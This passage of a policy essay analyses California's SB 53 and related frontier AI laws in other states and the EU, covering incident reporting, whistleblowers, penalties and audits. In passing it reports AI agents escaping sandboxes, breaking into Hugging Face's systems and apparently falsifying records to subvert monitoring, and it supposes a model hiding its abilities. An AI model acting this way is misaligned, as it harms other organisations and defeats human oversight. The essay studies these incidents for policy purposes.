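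Because SB 53 did not clearly require a report, the public depended on what Hugging Face and OpenAI chose to reveal. Hugging Face had detected and stopped the intrusion itself, days before OpenAI connected it to its own tests. OpenAI later gave METR and Redwood more than a thousand unredacted transcripts, which is generous by industry standards. But it excluded earlier incidents during training, its own investigation and its planned remedies from their review, and it could redact information that was not already public. The reviewers also needed OpenAI's invitation, whereas federal air-crash investigators do not need the airline's. METR stood by its conclusions but acknowledged that its wish not to discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future had influenced some drafting and redaction decisions.

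Even a compulsory report may not help other developers if it remains confidential. In 2019 Kaiser Health News revealed that the FDA had let some device manufacturers file reports in a hidden database instead of its public one. In 2016 the public database received 84 reports of injuries or malfunctions involving surgical staplers, while the hidden one received nearly 10,000 reports of malfunctions. Surgeons who checked the public figures would have thought the staplers much safer than they were.

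From 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must send the legislature and the Governor an annual report that combines information from the incidents it has reviewed and leaves out identifying details. Because there are so few frontier developers, the Office may have to remove almost everything a rival would need to find the same flaw in its own systems. Some secrecy is necessary, since a published account of an unrepaired weakness could help attackers. The Office could send the technical details privately to other developers, but SB 53 does not explicitly provide for this, and names only the legislature, the Governor, the federal government and state agencies as possible recipients.

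### Whistleblowers

An employee may know about a danger that the company has not tested for or has kept quiet about. In June 2024, current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind argued in an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, that ordinary whistleblower protection was inadequate. They wrote that it focused on illegal activity, while many of the risks that concerned them were not yet regulated.

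SB 53 protects some warnings about conduct that breaks no law. A covered employee may disclose information if it gives them reasonable cause to believe that a catastrophic risk from the developer's work creates a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety. The employee may also report a violation of SB 53 itself, and does not have to be right in either case.

If the employer retaliates, the employee can sue. If the retaliation was a dismissal, for example, and the employee shows that the disclosure probably contributed to it, the employer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway for legitimate reasons. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel, send monthly updates to each person who uses it, and share the disclosures every quarter with directors and officers, except those accused in them.

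The test for whether reporting a danger is protected is hard to apply when the science is immature. Suppose a security engineer at OpenAI had noticed agents escaping their sandboxes in June 2026. The engineer could have described the flaw precisely, which would help to show that the danger was specific. But the law also required reasonable cause to believe that the danger was substantial and resulted from a catastrophic risk as the law defines it. A court might well have agreed that an escape by skilled hacking agents met that test, but the engineer would have had to risk their career by reporting it before finding out.

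A researcher who suspected that a model was hiding its abilities would have a harder time, because the evidence might be only a strange pattern of test results. The internal channel is safer here, since the researcher need only believe in good faith that the information indicates a danger. But the warning then goes to the company whose judgment the researcher doubts.

SB 53 also defines a covered employee narrowly, as one responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer in another department who saw the agents' messages might not qualify, and neither would an independent contractor. Other employees keep the general protection in California's Labor Code, which covers reports that an employer has broken the law. They would be protected if they reported that OpenAI had breached its own framework, because that violates SB 53, but they would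 have less protection for reporting a danger the framework did not address.

Covered employees must also choose the right recipient for a warning about danger. The law lists the Attorney General, a federal authority, a person with authority over the employee, and a covered colleague who has authority to investigate or correct the problem. It does not list journalists, outside researchers, or the Office of Emergency Services, even though members of the public can report critical safety incidents to that office.

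### Whether the rules still need a definition of catastrophe

Casper and colleagues argued that a government could adopt process rules without assuming that a particular risk was real. The Hugging Face case complicates that argument because OpenAI's duty to report depended on whether the deception showed a materially increased catastrophic risk. A whistleblower's protection can depend on a similar judgment. An opponent of SB 1047 could fairly say that SB 53 requires officials to make the same uncertain estimates for a different purpose.

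Much of this problem comes from how SB 53 was drafted, and the legislature could fix it. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August 2026 OpenAI asked the state to strengthen the law, which it had earlier opposed. According to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, the company wanted developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for conduct that could bypass another company's security controls and compromise its confidential information. The same description would work as a trigger for incident reports, because an engineer can establish whether a model entered another company's system without having to estimate the chance of a catastrophe.

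Legislators would still have to guess which events tend to come before a disaster. Aviation regulators learned much of this from crashes, but nobody has investigated an AI catastrophe. A list of reportable events based on break-ins might omit the warning signs of a biological attack. But a mistake in such a list does much less harm than a mistaken ban on a model. If the list includes a harmless kind of event, developers write some unnecessary reports, and if it omits an important one, the legislature or an agency can add it.

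Too many reports could also bury the important ones. The Office of Emergency Services told Mission Local that SB 53 was never meant to cover every cybersecurity incident at an AI company, which is reasonable. METR has suggested a way to limit the burden, described in The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. Companies would log every incident in which an agent misbehaved but investigate only the most serious in depth, ideally with independent researchers. A law could similarly require a short record of every sandbox escape and a full report only when the model reached somebody else's system.

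### Whether information protects anyone

Information can stop an attack only if somebody acts on it, and SB 53 gives the state no power to halt a test or withdraw a model because of an incident report. The Attorney General can seek a penalty from a large developer that fails to report, makes a misleading statement or breaks its own framework. A developer that reported honestly and followed its framework would comply, even if the framework was weak.

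The state may not learn that a company has failed to comply. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objected that the law includes no systematic way to check compliance, so enforcement depends on media reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. At the hearing on the attack, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53.

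Supporters can answer that people other than the regulator can often act. If Hugging Face had known that OpenAI's agents were escaping from their sandboxes, it might have looked for intruders earlier. TWA would not have needed a new law to warn its pilots about the approach to Dulles. The state can also use its existing powers. Attorney General Rob Bonta announced an investigation into the attack even though officials had found no duty to report it.

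Evidence from other industries is mixed on whether publicity alone makes people safer. Los Angeles County began requiring restaurants to display hygiene grades in 1998. Jin and Leslie (2003) estimated that the grades reduced hospital admissions for food-borne illness by about 20 percent. Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019) reanalysed the data, found no such effect, and attributed the decline to the end of an earlier salmonella outbreak. Diners can at least avoid a restaurant with a poor grade, but Hugging Face could not have avoided an OpenAI test by declining to buy OpenAI's products.

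The legislature may be the most important user of this information. Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) present SB 53 in *Trust but Verify* as a way to generate the evidence that later policies need, and warn that California must ensure the government receives enough information about serious incidents. On that view, the law's lack of stronger powers is acceptable for a time, but its narrow definition of an incident is a serious fault. If the law does not require developers to report an event like the attack on Hugging Face, legislators may learn about the next one only when a company or its victim decides to tell them.

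## How the argument shaped SB 53

SB 53 keeps several of SB 1047's process rules but drops its main substantive ones. A legislator might have written such a law because they thought AI safety science was too immature to support a duty to prevent catastrophe, because they wanted the governor's signature, or because they had given in to the industry. Each motive would have led to different changes to the bill, so the bill's history helps distinguish between them.

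### The reasons in the veto message

Newsom (2024) gave several reasons for vetoing SB 1047, and only one was a demand for scientific evidence. He objected that the bill could give the public a false sense of security, because it covered only the largest and most expensive models when smaller, specialised ones might prove just as dangerous. He also objected that it ignored where people used a system, so a large model would have faced the same strict standards even for the most basic functions. He worried about innovation, and he wanted a solution informed by an "empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities", which presumably means evidence about what the systems can do and how fast they are improving.

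This request and Lofgren's objection both appealed to evidence, but they were less alike than that suggests. Lofgren had complained that developers lacked standardised tests for dangerous capabilities, and had said that the science of making AI safe was in its infancy. Newsom said that the technology itself was still in its infancy, and did not write that tests were missing or that developers would be unable to comply. He noted that strategies for dealing with catastrophic risk were changing rapidly, but concluded that the law therefore had to be adaptable. He also wrote that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, that developers must adopt safety protocols, and that bad actors should face severe consequences.

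Newsom signed SB 53 a year after vetoing SB 1047, which suggests that his objections to the earlier bill's focus on size and its inattention to where models are used were not decisive. SB 53 has the same threshold of 10^26 operations, reserves its heavier duties for companies with high revenue, and takes no more account of where people use a model. But it does respond to his demand for evidence, and it asks much less of developers. He may have thought a crude threshold tolerable in a law that mostly requires disclosure, which would be reasonable, since misclassifying a model does less harm when the resulting duties are lighter.

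### What the working group concluded from immature science

The working group that Newsom set up after the veto included some of the people who had called for better evidence in 2024. Fei-Fei Li, Rishi Bommasani, Daniel Ho, Percy Liang and Dawn Song, who had signed *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy*, helped write the group's report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*. Reviewers of a draft included Ion Stoica, who had asked Newsom to veto SB 1047, and Yoshua Bengio and Lawrence Lessig, who had asked him to sign it.

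Bommasani and colleagues conceded "the immaturity of the scientific foundations of modern AI", including the lack of a rigorous science of evaluation. Opponents of SB 1047 had said much the same, but the working group concluded that AI policy would have to use a wider range of evidence than medicine, which has stronger scientific foundations and can prioritise evidence from randomised trials. Because even this wider range of evidence was limited, the group recommended evidence-generating policy, meaning rules whose first purpose is to produce the information that later rules need.

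One of the group's arguments for the wider range of evidence is weak. Bommasani and colleagues observe that people can reliably predict that a nuclear weapon would cause extensive harm without seeing one explode. They can do so because physicists have a well-tested theory of how such weapons work. Nobody has a comparable theory of how a language model will behave, so the example supports acting on predictions only where the underlying science is good.

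Their examples of successful regulation raise a similar difficulty. Volvo introduced the three-point seat belt in 1959, and the United States required belts in new cars from 1968 without making cars unaffordable or American manufacturers less competitive. But engineers could test belts in crashes and show that they worked. Lofgren could have accepted this example, since it shows the value of a substantive rule once people can test the safeguard.

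The group's case for disclosure is stronger. Bommasani and colleagues argue that AI companies are not yet at the Pareto frontier, where they could reveal more about their safety practices only by giving up some security or trade secrets. Because the industry's norms are as immature as its technology, companies could disclose more with little harm to either. They already have much of the information, and rivals know some of it. In the 2024 edition of the Foundation Model Transparency Index, the major developers averaged 47 percent for openness about risks and 31 percent for openness about what they did to reduce them.

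The group also reported that the evidence of danger had grown since the veto, which partly provided the trajectory analysis Newsom had requested. OpenAI's o3 had outperformed 94 percent of expert virologists on a test, and Anthropic had added safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model needed them. But Bommasani and colleagues took no position on any particular bill, and their principles included neither a duty of care nor a ban on risky releases.

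They did not think immature science was a reason to leave testing to the companies. They called third-party assessment essential because developers alone could not fully understand a new and complex technology. They also favoured a legal safe harbour for independent researchers, whom companies could otherwise ban from their services or sue for looking for flaws. More than 350 researchers and advocates had asked for such protection in March 2024.

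### How the bill grew after the report

No version of SB 53 contained SB 1047's duty of reasonable care or its ban on releasing an unreasonably risky model. The veto of SB 1047 is the obvious explanation. The working group's report cannot have caused Wiener to abandon those provisions, because he introduced the bill in January 2025, ten weeks before the group published a draft. The version the Senate passed in May, by 37 votes to none, consisted of whistleblower protections and CalCompute, the public computing cluster. Lofgren had supported both when they were part of SB 1047.

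The report then helped strengthen the bill considerably. It appeared on 17 June, and by 8 July Wiener had amended SB 53 to require large developers to publish a safety protocol, explain their risk assessments when they released a model, and report serious incidents. In an analysis for a hearing on 16 July, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection acknowledged that some critics thought the evidence was too limited to justify regulation. The committee presented the bill as a "light-touch approach" that would carry out the working group's recommendations.

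The committee also persuaded Wiener to add duties for developers. They would have to publish the capability thresholds they used to identify dangerous models, so that outside experts could test the models against the same thresholds. They would have to tell the Attorney General when a model first crossed a threshold, and to disclose whether they could shut down the models under their control. SB 1047 would have required developers to have that ability, but the committee stressed that SB 53 would require only the disclosure.

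The most important addition was a yearly independent audit. Commenters on the working group's draft had warned that outside evaluators were few and lacked agreed standards. The committee took this concern seriously but did not think it justified letting developers assess themselves indefinitely, which it compared to students grading their own exams. It set the first audits for 2030 to give the "nascent industry" of AI auditors time to grow, and argued that government should help create a useful market that would not develop without it. The delay treated the immaturity of audit methods as a problem that people could solve by a set date.

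### What the amendments of September 2025 removed

In its next analysis, on 11 September, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed the removal of the audits among more than a dozen changes that had narrowed the bill "to address opposition concerns". The table compares SB 1047 as the legislature passed it with the July version of SB 53, including the committee's amendments, and with the law that Newsom signed.

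| Provision | SB 1047, final text | SB 53, July 2025 | SB 53 as signed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duty to prevent harm | Reasonable care to put appropriate safeguards in place | None | None |
| Ban on unreasonably risky release | Yes | None, but the developer must explain its decision to release | None, but a large developer must summarise its risk assessments |
| Shutdown capability | Required | Developer must disclose whether it has one | No specific requirement |
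| Independent audits | Yearly from 2026 | Yearly from 2030 | None, but a large developer must describe its use of outside assessors |
| Published framework | Developer must write, follow and publish it, with redactions | Developer must write, implement and publish it, with redactions | Large developer must write, implement, comply with and publish it, with redactions |
| Maximum penalty | 10 percent of the cost of training computation, or 30 percent for a repeat violation, if there was harm or an imminent threat | $10,000 to $1 million, depending on knowledge and danger, and $10 million for repeating the worst kind of violation | $1 million per violation, for large developers only |

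Several of the September amendments removed duties that revealed how good the measurements were and kept duties that depended on unreliable measurements. If concern about immature science had guided these amendments, they should have done the opposite.

Immature science is a poor explanation for dropping the audits from SB 53, because the 2030 start date already left time for the science to mature. Auditors would also have had a relatively limited job under the July version. They would have checked whether a developer followed its own protocol, and whether the protocol was clear enough to support meaningful conclusions about the developer's safety practices. An auditor doesn't need a validated test for catastrophic risk to find out whether a company ran the tests it promised.

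The amendments also removed two disclosure requirements from the July text that would have been especially useful while the science was weak. A developer would have had to publish any limitations in the assessments behind its decision to release a model, and state how far outsiders could reproduce its results. The July text also required "specific detail" on each subject in a developer's framework, while the signed law requires the developer to describe its "approach".

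Amendments to SB 53 made its incident rule depend more heavily on uncertain science. The July version covered a model that deceived its developer to get around controls or monitoring, except in a test designed to elicit such behaviour. The September version also required the deception to show a materially increased catastrophic risk. That condition later made it unclear whether OpenAI had to report the attack on Hugging Face. The amendments also dropped the duty to report when a model first crossed a capability threshold. OpenAI disclosed GPT-6 Astra's Critical rating voluntarily, but another developer could leave such a finding out of an incident report.

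The amendment lowered the maximum penalty for the worst violations but raised it for minor ones. The July version reserved its $10 million maximum for a developer that had knowingly committed a dangerous violation more than once. For an unknowing violation that created no material danger, such as publishing a document late, the limit was $10,000, and the developer had 30 days to correct the mistake without paying anything. The signed law sets one limit of $1 million for every violation by a large developer, although the amount must depend on the violation's severity. A court no longer has to decide whether a violation created a material risk of catastrophe before choosing the range of penalties, so this amendment did reduce the law's dependence on risk estimates.

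SB 53's maximum penalty is small for a large developer. Only companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue count as large developers, so a single penalty is always less than 0.2 percent of revenue. Under SB 1047, the maximum would have been at least about $10 million, or 10 percent of the $100 million in training costs that brought a model under the bill. But the state could have sought that penalty only after harm or an imminent threat, while SB 53 lets it seek a penalty for a breach that has endangered nobody.

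### Keeping one's own promises

The signed law says more explicitly than the July version that a large developer must comply with its own framework. The Attorney General can therefore enforce a developer's promises, but the law sets no standard for judging whether those promises are good enough.

Suppose one company states in its framework that it will not release a model with expert-level skill in virology unless its filter stops 99 percent of a specified set of attacks. A second company promises only to apply the safeguards it considers appropriate. Both then release equally capable models with filters that stop 95 percent of the attacks. The first company has broken the law, but the second probably has not, although its model is just as dangerous.

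This gives companies a reason to make their promises vague. Vagueness can help them answer complaints, as when OpenAI responded to The Midas Project's complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex partly by conceding that its framework was ambiguous. The law limits vagueness somewhat by listing subjects that every framework must address, including capability thresholds, safeguards, the security of model weights and the risks of internal use. A company that says almost nothing about one of these subjects invites public criticism, but proving that it violated the law is harder.

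Companies can also weaken their promises. They must publish a justification within 30 days of a change, but no official has to accept it. In its letter supporting the bill, which the committee reproduced, Anthropic argued that without SB 53 developers might face growing incentives to "dial back" their safety programmes to compete. The law still allows a company to weaken its framework, but requires it to do so publicly, which may embarrass it.

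A developer can keep its more ambitious promises out of the framework that SB 53 requires. In December 2025 Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to meet SB 53's requirements, and described its Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary policy that could go beyond the law. Two months later it removed the voluntary policy's pledge to pause. SB 53 still forbids false statements about how a company manages catastrophic risk, but openly abandoning a voluntary pledge is not a false statement.

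This enforcement system resembles what Anthropic had proposed for the period before any harm occurred, citing the immature science. But SB 53 left out the other half of Anthropic's proposal, which would have had a court consider the quality of the developer's protocol after a catastrophe. Victims would have to rely on ordinary negligence law, under which a court could still ask whether the developer's promises had been adequate.

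### Lobbying, the governor and Washington

The industry's 2025 letters relied much less on the argument that the science was immature than its 2024 letters did. In a joint letter that the committee quoted at length, CalChamber, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and TechNet objected to the exclusion of small developers, unclear responsibility for modified models, the risk of leaking trade secrets, and the penalties. They came closest to the earlier argument when they criticized the whistleblower clause, writing that people in research and development might disagree significantly about which actions posed a risk. They did not repeat CalChamber's earlier claim that developers could not meet the bill's requirements, perhaps because companies were already publishing safety frameworks voluntarily.

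The committee attributed the September amendments to the opposition, so lobbying is the best-supported explanation for them, though it does not explain every detail. The three trade groups wanted the law to cover risky models whatever the size of the company, but the amendments raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million. The groups also asked for at least 60 days to correct a violation, and the signed law contains no such period. They remained opposed unless the legislature made further changes. Other companies and associations may have made different requests in private, which would not appear in the published letters.

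The risk of a second veto probably mattered from the start. Newsom was still governor, and the California legislature had not overridden a veto for more than four decades. Basing the bill on the recommendations of Newsom's own experts made it harder for him to reject. In his statement to the committee, Wiener discussed the veto and the working group before describing what the bill would do. He may also have found the group's reasoning convincing. The July amendments are not evidence either way, because he would have added the group's recommendations even if he only wanted to avoid a veto.

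The September amendments are more informative, because they moved the bill away from the report. The working group had called outside assessment essential, yet the legislature removed the audits and never added the safe harbour for researchers. If Wiener's only aim had been to follow the governor's experts, he would have had good reason to keep the audits. More likely, he or the bill's other supporters judged that they had to reduce industry opposition for the bill to pass the Assembly or win Newsom's signature.

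The effect of federal pressure on the bill is harder to trace. In the summer of 2025 Congress considered a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, which the Senate rejected 99 to 1 on 1 July. Wiener expanded SB 53 a week later. The threat of a moratorium may have held him back until then, but the timing is equally consistent with a response to the publication of the working group's report. President Trump's executive order against state AI laws came in December 2025, after Newsom had signed the bill, so it cannot have influenced the text.

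One clause of SB 53 reflects the federal question by allowing the Office of Emergency Services to designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document as a substitute for parts of the act, if it is at least as strict and aims to manage catastrophic risk. In August 2025 OpenAI had asked Newsom for a broader provision, under which California would treat developers as compliant if they had joined comparable federal or European arrangements. The committee thought the clause might lay the groundwork for a national standard for incident reports. Anthropic also said it would prefer federal rules, but that AI would advance before Washington reached a consensus.

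The argument from immature science seems to have influenced the kind of law California passed more than its final details. It gave Newsom a reason to reject SB 1047 without denying the danger, and gave Wiener a way to return with a bill that the governor could present as based on evidence. It also helped persuade Anthropic, which praised SB 53 in its letter for choosing "disclosure requirements rather than the prescriptive technical mandates" of the year before. But it does not explain why the bill lost the audits and the disclosures about weak tests, provisions that the argument's more careful advocates had good reason to want.

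### The law's first year

SB 53's publication rules soon let outsiders check whether AI developers had kept their promises, as the Midas Project's February 2026 complaint against OpenAI showed. But resolving that complaint would not have shown whether the safeguards OpenAI had promised were sufficient.

The attack on Hugging Face in July was a harder test of SB 53. State officials concluded that the law did not require a report, although Attorney General Rob Bonta began an investigation. Under the bill's July 2025 wording, OpenAI would have had a much weaker case for not reporting the attack, because the main remaining question would have been whether its agents had falsified their records to subvert the company's controls or monitoring.

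The law provides for little official information in its first year. The annual reports from the Office of Emergency Services and the Department of Technology, and the Attorney General's summary of whistleblower reports, begin only in 2027. Developers' summaries of risks from internal use remain confidential, whereas the July 2025 version of the bill would have required developers to publish those assessments.

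Rebecca Bauer-Kahan later doubted whether anyone was complying with SB 53. The audits her committee had added to the bill would have addressed that doubt, but the first would not have taken place until 2030.

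## Audits and duties that tighten as the science develops

The Assembly committee's plan to begin audits in 2030 applied a more general idea, that a legislature can enact a duty now and let its requirements change as the science develops. It can define the duty by reference to the state of the art, delay its start, or have independent auditors check compliance. Someone who thinks AI safety science is immature could accept any of these designs because none writes today's methods into statute, but each depends on someone doing the scientific work that is still missing.

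### Duties that refer to the state of the art

A duty to follow the state of the art assumes that officials or judges can identify the best current methods, but not that those methods are good enough. German nuclear law shows how much the wording of such a duty matters. The Atomic Energy Act required reactor operators to take the precautions necessary under the state of science and technology, but did not list them. In 1978, the Federal Constitutional Court upheld this open wording in a case about a reactor at Kalkar, partly because a fixed list would have become outdated.

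The court compared three standards. Officials can apply the "generally accepted rules" of engineering by finding out what most practitioners do, but those rules lag behind the technology. The "state of technology" is more current, but officials must take sides when engineers disagree. The "state of science and technology" is the strictest, because an operator cannot get a licence if scientists consider a precaution necessary but engineers cannot yet provide it. That standard could block the release of a frontier model if no adequate safeguard existed, while the state of technology would require only the best safeguard available.

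The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to evaluate them with "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art". Developers must also assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. These duties apply to general-purpose models that pose a systemic risk, which the Act presumes of any model whose training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The duties began in August 2025. A year later the European Commission gained the power to enforce them with fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also order a developer to restrict or withdraw a model.

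A voluntary Code of Practice, which independent experts wrote and the Commission published in July 2025, supplies most of the detail of these duties until formal European standards exist. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, and Meta refused. Signatories set their own criteria for acceptable risk and promise to proceed with a model only if it meets them. They must also have qualified outsiders evaluate the model, unless it is at least as safe as one already assessed. A company that searches early and finds no qualified evaluator may go ahead without one, but it must allow for the added uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. The company makes the first judgment of how much that uncertainty should count against release.

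American states have less to refer to. In January 2025, NIST published a second draft of AI 800-1, the guidance on misuse that Wiener cited against Lofgren in 2024. It took comments until March and appears never to have issued a final version. SB 53 requires large developers to describe how they incorporate national standards into their safety frameworks, but for misuse they still have only a draft to incorporate, and a state cannot make NIST finish it.

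### New York's change of course

A state can avoid that dependence by letting its own agency write the details, as New York eventually did. The RAISE Act that the legislature first passed, in June 2025, instead set a substantive rule. Under that rule, a large developer could not have released a frontier model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as the death or serious injury of 100 or more people, according to Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*. This rule was close to the ban in SB 1047 and would have been as hard for a court to apply.

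Governor Kathy Hochul responded with a proposal that copied SB 53 almost word for word, and legislators negotiated some stronger provisions back in (Route Fifty, *Hochul signs watered down AI regs*, 2025). The New York State Senate's amended *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* repealed the 2025 article, including the ban. It also cut the maximum penalties by nine tenths, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for any later one (Morrison Foerster, *New York Amends the RAISE Act*). Hochul presented the amendments as a way to share a common standard with California, so they are poor evidence that she thought the ban unworkable.

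The final law takes effect on 1 January 2027 and gives rulemaking power to a new office in the Department of Financial Services, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026). Fees from developers will fund the office. If researchers agree on a better way to report cheating in evaluations, for instance, the office might be able to require it without waiting for the legislature. But an agency can only fill in duties that its statute contains, so the office presumably could not bring back the ban. Rulemaking can make the law more exact as the science develops, but only another statute could limit what developers release.

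### Duties that begin later

Lawmakers who delay the start of a rule assume that people will use the time to prepare. The EU made this assumption for AI systems that it classes as high-risk because of how people use them, such as software that screens job applicants. Most of the rules for these systems were to begin on 2 August 2026, and the rules for AI inside regulated products, such as medical devices, a year later. In the meantime, European standards bodies were supposed to write technical standards that companies could follow.

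The standards were late. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the duties, citing the missing standards and guidance and member states' delays in appointing the authorities that would apply the rules. It wanted the duties to begin a set time after it confirmed that the standards were available, and by fixed final dates at the latest. The European Parliament and the member states preferred fixed dates alone, and settled on 2 December 2027 for most high-risk uses and 2 August 2028 for regulated products. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, the change took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the first of the original deadlines.

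Opponents of early legislation can fairly cite this as a duty enacted before anyone had worked out how to meet it. But companies could still comply without the missing standards. A company that follows an official European standard is legally presumed to comply, while one without a standard to follow has to justify its own methods, which is slower and riskier. The EU also kept the duties for the most capable models in place, although the science behind them is probably less mature than that of checking a hiring tool. Those duties could start on time because the AI Act allowed a code of practice to be used in place of formal standards, and experts wrote the code in less than a year.

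Colorado's experience is more discouraging. Its 2024 law was to require the developers and users of AI in decisions such as hiring and lending to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination, starting in February 2026. Governor Jared Polis signed it with misgivings about the burden on companies and the prospect of conflicting state laws, and asked legislators to improve it before it took effect. They could not agree on changes, and in August 2025 they postponed the start to June 2026. In May 2026, before the law had applied, they replaced it. The new version, which starts in January 2027, drops the duty of reasonable care and relies mainly on notices, explanations of unfavourable decisions and an opportunity for human review.

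The stated objections in Colorado were about cost, complexity and how to divide responsibility between the companies that make AI systems and those that use them. Better tests for discrimination would have made compliance cheaper but would not have settled who was responsible. Legislators spent the delay renegotiating the duty, and its opponents used the time at least as well as its supporters did. A start date set years ahead is therefore a weaker commitment than it looks, particularly when the law does not assign anyone to prepare for it.

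### Compliance audits and safety audits

An auditor can check whether a developer followed its own framework, or judge whether its model is safe. Suppose a developer commits in its framework to run five tests of whether a model can help someone build biological weapons, and to have a senior official review the results before release. A compliance auditor would check the records to see whether the developer ran all five tests on the version it released, and whether the official saw the results in time to object. This takes access and some technical skill. A safety auditor would have to decide whether the tests could have detected the danger and whether the remaining risk was acceptable. Only these safety judgments need a mature science of evaluation.

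A compliance audit can approve an unsafe product. The French company Poly Implant Prothèse filled breast implants with industrial silicone while a German certification body, TÜV Rheinland, repeatedly approved its quality system. The company hid the evidence before the auditors' announced visits, and French inspectors exposed the fraud only in 2010. The European Court of Justice later held that the rules of the time did not generally require such auditors to inspect the implants or make unannounced visits. An AI developer could easily mislead its auditors in the same way if they saw only the documents it had prepared for them.

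*SB 813* (California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, 2026) reproduces a June 2026 proposal from Anthropic for a review that falls between the two. An independent evaluator would read a developer's risk report, examine the developer's most capable models and publish an opinion on the report's rigour and conclusions. Like the reviewer of a safety case, the evaluator could find that a conclusion didn't follow from the evidence, even without being able to calculate the risk.

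### What Illinois requires

Illinois is the first state to require audits of frontier developers. SB 315 passed the Senate 52–5 and the House 110–0, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic supported it, and Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July 2026 (Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*). Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the law as a shift from having companies document how they manage risk to having them demonstrate that their processes work as intended.

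Illinois's law, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, largely copies SB 53, including its computation and revenue thresholds. From 1 January 2028, a large developer must also hire an independent auditor every year. The auditor reports whether the company has "substantially complied" with the section on safety frameworks and transparency, describes any material deviations, and assesses the company's internal controls. The auditor must also explain its methods, and the lead auditor must sign the report. Within 30 days, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report.

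This is mostly a compliance audit, so the weakness of evaluation science is not a good objection to it. The one exception is that the section the auditor checks also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. To judge whether a company misled the public by calling its model low-risk, an auditor has to form some view of the evidence. The act makes this easier by excusing statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances, so the auditor can examine what the company knew instead of recalculating the risk.

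Other parts of the act limit what an audit could find. The auditor gets all materials "reasonably necessary" for the work, including unredacted documents, but the act does not mention access to the model. The company can forbid copying and require the auditor to read documents on its premises. The audit does not cover the separate section on incident reporting, so an auditor would look into an unreported incident only if it involved the company's framework or public statements. Illinois also adopted California's definition of a critical safety incident, five days before OpenAI's agents began the attack on Hugging Face that exposed gaps in that definition. Developers in Illinois will have 72 hours to report an incident, instead of California's 15 days, but they can raise the same doubt about whether an incident qualifies.

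The law requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". Accountants have such standards, but frontier AI has no agreed equivalents yet. An auditor in 2028 could borrow general rules from accounting, but would have to decide largely alone how many of a developer's test runs to examine and which deviations from a framework are material.

### California's voluntary system

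By July 2026, California legislators had removed independent audit requirements from at least four AI bills, including SB 53, and the Assembly's privacy committee noted that no bill with an audit requirement had become law. On 9 September, Newsom signed two bills meant to build up the auditing profession first.

The text of SB 813 on GovBuddy (*SB 813*, 2026) requires the state's Government Operations Agency to write rules by 1 January 2028 for designating "independent verification organizations". These organisations must be able to assess an AI system's risks and explain their methods, so their work would be close to a safety audit. Developers do not have to hire one. In a lawsuit over harm from a model, a court may consider an audit done to a recognised standard, but the audit is not conclusive.

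An earlier version of SB 813 would have created a commission to write the safety standards. CalChamber objected that seven members could not have enough expertise for every use of AI. Under the final law, each organisation proposes its own benchmarks and methods, and the agency judges whether the organisation is competent. This suits an immature science because the state does not have to choose one test and can compare the results of several approaches. But two designated organisations could reach opposite conclusions about the same model, and a developer could hire whichever was more likely to approve it.

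The companion bill, AB 1405, creates a public registry of AI auditors by 1 January 2029. From that date, nobody may sell or conduct the audits it covers without registering, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). SB 813 defines a covered AI audit as one that assesses the internal controls a company needs to comply with state law. It does not require the verification organisations to carry out these audits, so California has kept compliance checks separate from risk assessment.

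| Law | Status in autumn 2026 | What it adds | Who judges whether a model is safe enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, duties for the most capable models | In force, and enforceable since August 2026 | State-of-the-art evaluation, with outside evaluators under the Code | The developer, subject to the Commission |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended | Signed, begins January 2027 | A state office that can issue rules | The developer |
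| Illinois SB 315 | Signed, audits begin January 2028 | Yearly compliance audits | The developer |
| California SB 813 | Signed, designation rules due by January 2028 | Voluntary assessment by designated organisations | The developer, with an outside opinion if it wants one |
| California AB 1405 | Signed, registry due by January 2029 | Registration and conduct rules for auditors | Not covered |

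### Whether qualified auditors exist

In a letter against AB 1405, CalChamber and three other trade groups called the AI auditing ecosystem "virtually non-existent" and said it lacked standard procedures, rules of professional conduct and the resources for complex audits. They were right about the lack of an organised profession. No state had yet designated or registered any auditors, and the Illinois deadline falls a year before California's registry has to open.

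Some organisations can already do parts of a frontier AI audit. METR, Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute know how to evaluate models, but they are small and have less experience of auditing a company's controls. Large accountancy firms have that experience but know less about evaluating models. Illinois allows auditors to combine these skills, since they can qualify through experience of employing or contracting people with technical expertise in frontier safety. Such a team could probably check whether a developer kept its promises. It is much less likely to be able to certify a model as safe, and hiring more staff would not solve that problem.

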